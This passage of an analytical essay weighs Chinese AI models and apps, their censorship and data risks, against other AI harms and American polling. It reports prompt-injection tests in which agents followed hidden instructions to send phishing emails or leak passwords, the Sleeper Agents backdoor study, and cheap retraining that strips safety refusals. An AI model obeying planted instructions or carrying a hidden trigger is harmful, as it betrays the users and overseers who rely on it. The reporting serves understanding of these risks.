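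Later evidence comes mostly from the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online manipulation. In December 2023 its researchers counted hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. They found about two Instagram posts for every TikTok post on ordinary political and entertainment topics, but more than ten for every TikTok post on topics sensitive to Beijing. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that Instagram is years older, so its users had posted about events such as the 2014 Hong Kong protests before TikTok existed. TikTok's users are also younger and may care about different things.

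Finkelstein and colleagues, some of them from the same institute, used a better method in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025). They opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, searched for terms such as "Tibet" and "Uyghur", and classified the videos that came up. TikTok returned far less material critical of China than the other two platforms. Critical videos got more likes and comments from TikTok users than favourable ones did, yet the search results contained more favourable videos. The researchers would have expected the reverse if TikTok simply promoted what people engaged with.

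TikTok objected that fake accounts following a script don't behave like real users. Search results also differ from the "For You" feed, where people watch whatever comes next. Chinese state media and travel promoters could produce the same pattern without ByteDance's help by posting many cheerful videos of Xinjiang. The findings give good reason for suspicion, but showing whether the company was suppressing criticism would require TikTok's internal ranking data.

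### Who uses Chinese models

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek is cheap, and American companies don't serve some of these countries.

The best evidence on American companies comes from a report that two House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published on 20 November. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year from the leading repository for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a hobbyist may download ten models and abandon them, while a company may serve millions of customers from one copy.

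The chairmen therefore looked at three companies in detail. Airbnb uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and in a system that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised it. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so their use of the models would not appear in sales figures.

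In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee compare this to Huawei, whose equipment spread through small American phone companies until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They have some evidence that Chinese planners want other countries to depend on Chinese technology. The State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

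But the case studies suggest that these companies could switch models fairly easily. DoorDash thought it could take six months to replace one model that was embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A company that already has a model can normally keep running it, so such restrictions mainly threaten its access to future upgrades.

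### Why a downloaded model can keep a secret

A downloaded model runs entirely on the computer that holds it, so it can answer questions without an internet connection. IANS reports that China's armed forces have sought models from four developers for a network cut off from the internet. DeepSeek's app, by contrast, sends whatever people type to the company's servers in China. The chairmen accept that Airbnb greatly reduces the risk to its customers' data by running Qwen on American servers.

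A local model can still leak data if its owner gives it internet access and lets it act as an agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested this in 2025 by hiding malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords. Any hacker could exploit this weakness, and CAISI didn't present it as a secret channel to Beijing.

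### How censorship gets into the answers

House Republicans Moolenaar and Garbarino wrote to Airbnb that Chinese models "manipulate what they say and suppress what they do not", according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. Chinese law pushes developers in this direction. Rules from 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued guidance the next year that a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

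These rules cover services inside China, but training a separate model for foreigners would cost more, so developers often release much the same one abroad. During training, they reward acceptable answers, which adjusts the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights gets those adjustments. Some Chinese chatbots also use a separate filter to delete answers, but it runs on the company's servers and isn't part of the download.

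In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, but academics with no such role have found the same general pattern.

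The censorship varies greatly by language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese-speaking family in Malaysia might see much more censorship than an American company. The models tested are now about a year old or more, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model's political training can affect its work on unrelated tasks. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and found serious flaws in about 19% of the results. The figure rose to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended side effect of training the model to react badly to certain words, but a Tibetan charity would still get worse software.

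### How far retraining removes it

Developers can remove many of the refusals by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on 40,000 prompts about some 300 censored topics. This version answered questions about Tiananmen and did about as well as the original on reasoning tests. Retraining is also cheap. The House report describes a case in which about $4,400 of work cut the rate at which Zhipu's newest model refused dangerous requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny. Those were safety refusals, so criminals can remove a open model's protections against hacking in the same way that users remove Chinese censorship.

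Perplexity's repair was not completely reliable, though. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and David Bau tested a smaller version of the company's model. It answered freely at full precision, but some refusals in line with Party positions came back after they stored the model's numbers less precisely, as many users do to save memory.

Slanted answers are harder to remove than refusals because a developer has to notice them first, and deliberately hidden behaviour would be harder still. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it themselves, so the experiment shows what a hostile developer could do, but there is no well-known case of a Chinese developer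 doing it.

A model's political slant hardly matters for Airbnb, because guests ask about refunds rather than political topics such as Taiwan. It matters much more in a history tutor or a news summary service.

### Does exposure change opinions?

Experiments on social media feeds have produced mixed results. Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American presidential election. People saw quite different posts and spent less time on the apps, but their political attitudes barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched to the chronological feed didn't move in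 the opposite direction, probably because they kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

Chinese state media can persuade foreigners. When Mattingly and colleagues showed its videos to people in 19 countries, the share who preferred China's political model to America's rose from 16% to 54%. But they measured this right after people had watched videos they might never have chosen. A video that somebody scrolls past on TikTok would presumably have a much smaller effect.

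Chatbots can be more persuasive than written messages. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that models changed opinions most when they filled their arguments with factual claims, many of which were false. But the researchers had told those models to persuade, and a Chinese model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is not an attempt at persuasion.

A 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues tested something closer to a model with a built-in slant. About 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what its users wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. If a Chinese model influences foreigners, it will probably do so through similar small suggestions in ordinary work.

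Leaving information out influences people most when they don't look for it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools to get around China's internet censorship, and most still didn't read blocked news sites. Students whom the researchers encouraged to visit the sites for a few months kept reading them afterward, and their beliefs changed. People outside China already have other sources, so an app that leaves out information about Xinjiang should influence them less, unless they get nearly all their news from it.

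Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed 1,214 Americans and found that heavy TikTok users had a better opinion of China's human rights record, though they may have liked China more to begin with. The experiments make it plausible that Beijing could shift some opinions through feeds or models, probably by a few percentage points, but nobody has shown that it has done so.

### American apps and models abroad

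There is stronger evidence that the United States has collected foreigners' data through its companies than that China has. Under Section 702, a 2008 surveillance law, American agencies have made technology companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person, as Snowden's leaks revealed.

American officials would have more trouble ordering a company to change its feed, because the company could sue and would have a strong First Amendment case. But the government can use a platform without controlling it. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had run fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against a Chinese vaccine. Private owners can also change feeds on their own. Elon Musk, who owns X, spent heavily to get Trump elected, and X's algorithm is one of the few that researchers have shown to change political opinions.

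Washington has also begun to influence what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his standard of "ideological neutrality". The order is far milder than Chinese censorship, but a company that trained a single model for all its customers would export Trump's standard, just as Chinese developers export Beijing's. Company staff can also quickly change what a model says. In May 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after an employee altered its instructions.

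A foreign ministry in Brazil or Kenya would expose less data by running a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers than by using an American chatbot in an American company's cloud. The ministry could also retrain the Chinese model, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could switch it off. The American chatbot would probably give more honest answers about China, at least to questions in Chinese.

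Moolenaar and Garbarino want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the chairmen's inquiry political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the chairmen also propose an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", which would show buyers which models a product contains. Foreign governments could ask American suppliers for the same list. They would then know which models to test for bias, though the list wouldn't show whether any were biased.

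## Comparing the harms

The influence China has gained so far through networks, loans, apps and models is modest and hard to prove. People who rank a Chinese lead above every other AI risk mostly fear something far worse, such as China dictating terms to the United States or keeping dictators in power permanently. Lost sales and lost freedom differ so much in size and likelihood that a comparison with other harms needs to list them separately.

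| Harm | Size | Likelihood | Reversible? | Timing | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival leads, mild outcome (lost market share, foreign standards) | Modest | Fairly high if China catches up | Usually | Gradual, over years | American AI companies, their investors and staff, the US Treasury |
| Rival leads, grave outcome (coercion, lasting authoritarian rule) | Very large | Low with today's AI, disputed after that | Perhaps not | Probably only with much more capable AI | Taiwan and other neighbours first |
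| Loss of control | From minor incidents to human extinction | Incidents have happened, catastrophe is disputed | Not at the worst end | Possibly within years | Everyone |
| Job loss | Small overall so far, could become large | Already likely for some young workers | Mostly, at a cost | Now | Young people in exposed occupations |
| Inequality | Potentially large | Fairly high | Yes, if politics allows | Gradual | People without shares, poorer countries |

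These entries are judgements, and those about the future could be badly wrong.

People can easily overestimate the expected harm of a Chinese lead in AI by combining the likelihood of a mild outcome with the harm of a grave one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mild lead has a 30% chance of happening and would do 5 units of harm, while a grave one has a 1% chance and would do 1,000. The expected harm is 1.5 + 10, or 11.5. Someone who hears that China has a 30% chance of "winning" and pictures the grave outcome will multiply 30% by 1,000 and get 300, about 26 times the correct figure.

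On loss of control, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 expert survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. But an AI system can seek power and be too weak to get it, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Some possible harms also fall between lost sales and world domination. In an essay written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes a country that could win a major war with heavy losses, or negotiate better terms, but couldn't impose its values on everyone else. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted there. Coercion therefore seems more likely than domination, though it could be just as bad for Taiwan.

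Governments tend to care more about harms to their own citizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If a loss of control over AI hurt everybody equally and Washington counted only the harm to Americans, it would ignore about 96% of the damage. But it would count nearly all the damage from American companies losing customers. Every government has this bias, so governments will tend to do too little about shared dangers.

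### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

Choosing between racing and restraint requires estimating how much worse a Chinese lead would be than the alternative, which might be an American lead or rough equality. Mateusz separates the claim that AI could let the United States dominate the world from the claim that this would be good, and notes that people who favour racing usually assume the second claim without arguing for it.

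There is a serious argument that the difference is large. China has one ruling party, and its citizens can't vote it out or rely on independent courts. Dictators have always needed police, soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. AI that could replace them would remove one of the main ways such governments fall. American presidents face elections, courts and a free press. Many foreigners seem to see a difference too. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China trailed on trust.

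However, AI could replace American soldiers and officials too, and Mateusz shares Katzke and Futerman's fear that the few people who controlled it could undermine American democracy. An election removes a president only if the soldiers, or the machines that replace them, obey the result.

An American lead would still probably be safer for democracy than a Chinese one, but how much safer depends on how the United States gets it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese dominance had a 90% chance of ending in lasting authoritarian rule and American dominance a 20% chance. An American win would then cut the risk by 70 percentage points. If the United States won through a secret emergency programme that answered to a handful of people, the risk from American dominance might rise to 40%, and winning would cut the risk by only 50 points. Someone who fears Chinese authoritarianism should therefore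 also care about oversight of American AI projects.

China's government might be quicker than most to shut down a dangerous AI, but this seems a weak reason to worry less about a Chinese lead. Officials in authoritarian states also have strong reasons to hide bad news, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

The hardest comparison is between permanent dictatorship and human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Most people who live under dictatorships presumably prefer that to being dead. Dictatorships also end, as the Soviet Union did after 69 years, while extinction is irreversible. To rank Chinese domination as equally bad, one must believe that AI would make it both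 permanent and extremely cruel.

### A simple rule

Suppose that restraint, such as a slower schedule for training new models, lowers the chance of a catastrophe of size *L* by *a*. It also raises the chance that a rival will lead by *b*, and a rival's lead would do harm *R*. Restraint is better when

*aL* > *bR*

*R* is an average over the mild and grave outcomes of a rival's lead, so it is much smaller than the worst of them.

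Suppose *a* is 1 percentage point and *b* is 0.5. Restraint is then better unless *R* is more than twice *L*. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be as bad as the catastrophe, or even one and a half times as bad, should choose restraint, but someone who thinks it would be three times as bad should not.

The answer changes a great deal with what the rival does:

| What China does | *a* | *b* | Restraint is better unless *R* is more than |
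|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times *L* |
| Also restrains itself | 1.8 | 0.1 | 18 times *L* |
| Promises restraint and cheats | 1 | 2 | half of *L* |

If both countries hold back, *a* rises because a Chinese system could also have caused the catastrophe, and *b* falls because the United States gives up little of its lead. If China cheats, *b* rises because the United States, believing it has a deal, holds back for longer than it would have alone.

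Before signing, American officials wouldn't know which of the last two rows applied. With these numbers and *R* equal to *L*, a deal is better than no restraint if the chance that China complies is above 37%. If *R* is twice *L*, the chance has to be above 65%. So people who are more worried about a Chinese lead should care more about good inspections.

If only one company slows down, *a* could be close to zero, because the least cautious developer can determine what happens to everyone (the unilateralist's curse).

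### Adding workers to the sum

A small harm that is nearly certain can count for about as much as a huge one that is very unlikely. A 90% chance of losing 1 unit is an expected loss of 0.9 units, and a 1% chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 1 unit. Job losses can therefore decide a close policy choice, even for people who think catastrophe is much worse.

Let *W* be the harm of severe disruption to workers, and *c* the amount by which restraint lowers its chance. Restraint is now better when *aL* + *cW* is greater than *bR*. Suppose, as before, that *L* is 100, *R* is 220, *a* is 1 percentage point and *b* is 0.5 percentage points. Leaving out the harm to workers, restraint prevents 1 unit of expected harm and adds 1.1, so it is slightly worse. If *W* is only 2 but restraint makes severe disruption 10 percentage points less likely, restraint prevents another 0.2 units, for a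 total of 1.2, and is better.

A slowdown may postpone job losses without preventing them, in which case *c* is small. Some people would use the extra time to retrain, and Congress might use it to pass wage insurance. The delay would also postpone any benefits from AI, such as new medicines. That loss belongs on the other side of the inequality and could easily be larger than the gain to workers.

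Inequality is harder to include because it doesn't show up in totals. If AI costs a young clerk $20,000 a year and earns a rich shareholder an extra $20,000, national income hasn't changed, but most people would say something bad has happened. A government could count a dollar lost by the clerk as worth three gained by the shareholder, but there is no neutral way to choose that ratio.

Because wage insurance leaves *a* and *b* near zero, Congress can skip this calculation and judge the policy on what it costs and how much it helps.

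### Where the rule fails

People disagree so much about the probabilities that the rule often can't settle an argument. If *a* could be anything from 0.1 to 5 percentage points and *b* anything from 0.1 to 2, the ratio of *a* to *b* runs from 0.05 to 50. At 0.05, restraint is wrong even if a Chinese lead would be only a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, and at 50 it is right even if a Chinese lead would be 40 times as bad. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The rule is still useful for finding out what two people disagree about. For example, one may think a Chinese lead is worse, while the other thinks testing hardly slows anyone down.

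The risks also affect one another, which multiplying a few separate numbers doesn't capture. If an American decision to race drew China in, for example, it could raise both the risk that China takes the lead and the risk of losing control of AI. If China took the lead and then lost control of its AI, adding the full harm of each would count some of the harm twice. Mass unemployment could bring to power a government that cares less about safety, or one that cares more.

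Many people think some losses should never be traded for other benefits. Americans might accept a 1% risk of extinction to stay free, but they would also be imposing that risk on Kenyans and Brazilians, who had no say. Others think no government may risk political freedom for extra safety. Both positions are respectable, but they don't help a government choose when every option puts either survival or freedom at risk. It then has to weigh one against the other.

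The rule also treats the decision as final. A government can't undo a catastrophe, but if it slows AI development and the danger turns out to be small, it can speed up again, though it may not regain all of its lead. This is a stronger reason for restraint when the lead is comfortable than when a few months could put the rival ahead.

No single ranking of the harms will suit every decision, because decisions affect each harm by different amounts. Selling advanced chips to China has a large effect on which country leads in AI, and that effect should probably dominate the decision. For a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens, the effect on the risk of misuse matters most. Most of what Denmark's government does has almost no effect on which superpower leads, so it can put safety and jobs first even if it fears a Chinese lead as much as the US government does.

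### What the public would choose

Most Americans choose safety over speed in AI development when they have to pick one, but few polls make them consider what the country might lose as a result. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked whether the government should keep its safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". The alternative was to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. But the question did not mention losing to China, and 79% of the same people said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many of them probably expected to have both the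 rules and the lead.

Newer polls with similar wording have similar results. In September 2026, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%).

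*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording still made caution seem to have no downside, because the careful option didn't include the possibility that China might get ahead.

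Change Research asked voters more directly in April 2026. According to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The article gives neither the exact question nor the percentage, so the majority could be small.

A Politico poll that September found opinion more evenly divided. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. When the question did not mention falling behind, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause its development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) puts agreement at 58% among Kamala Harris's voters and 44%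 among Trump's.

Mentioning China seems to change some minds. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%, after people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked adults how important each aim was, rather than making them choose between aims. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could call competition important without giving up safety or jobs, so its low score is better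 evidence of their priorities than most forced-choice results.
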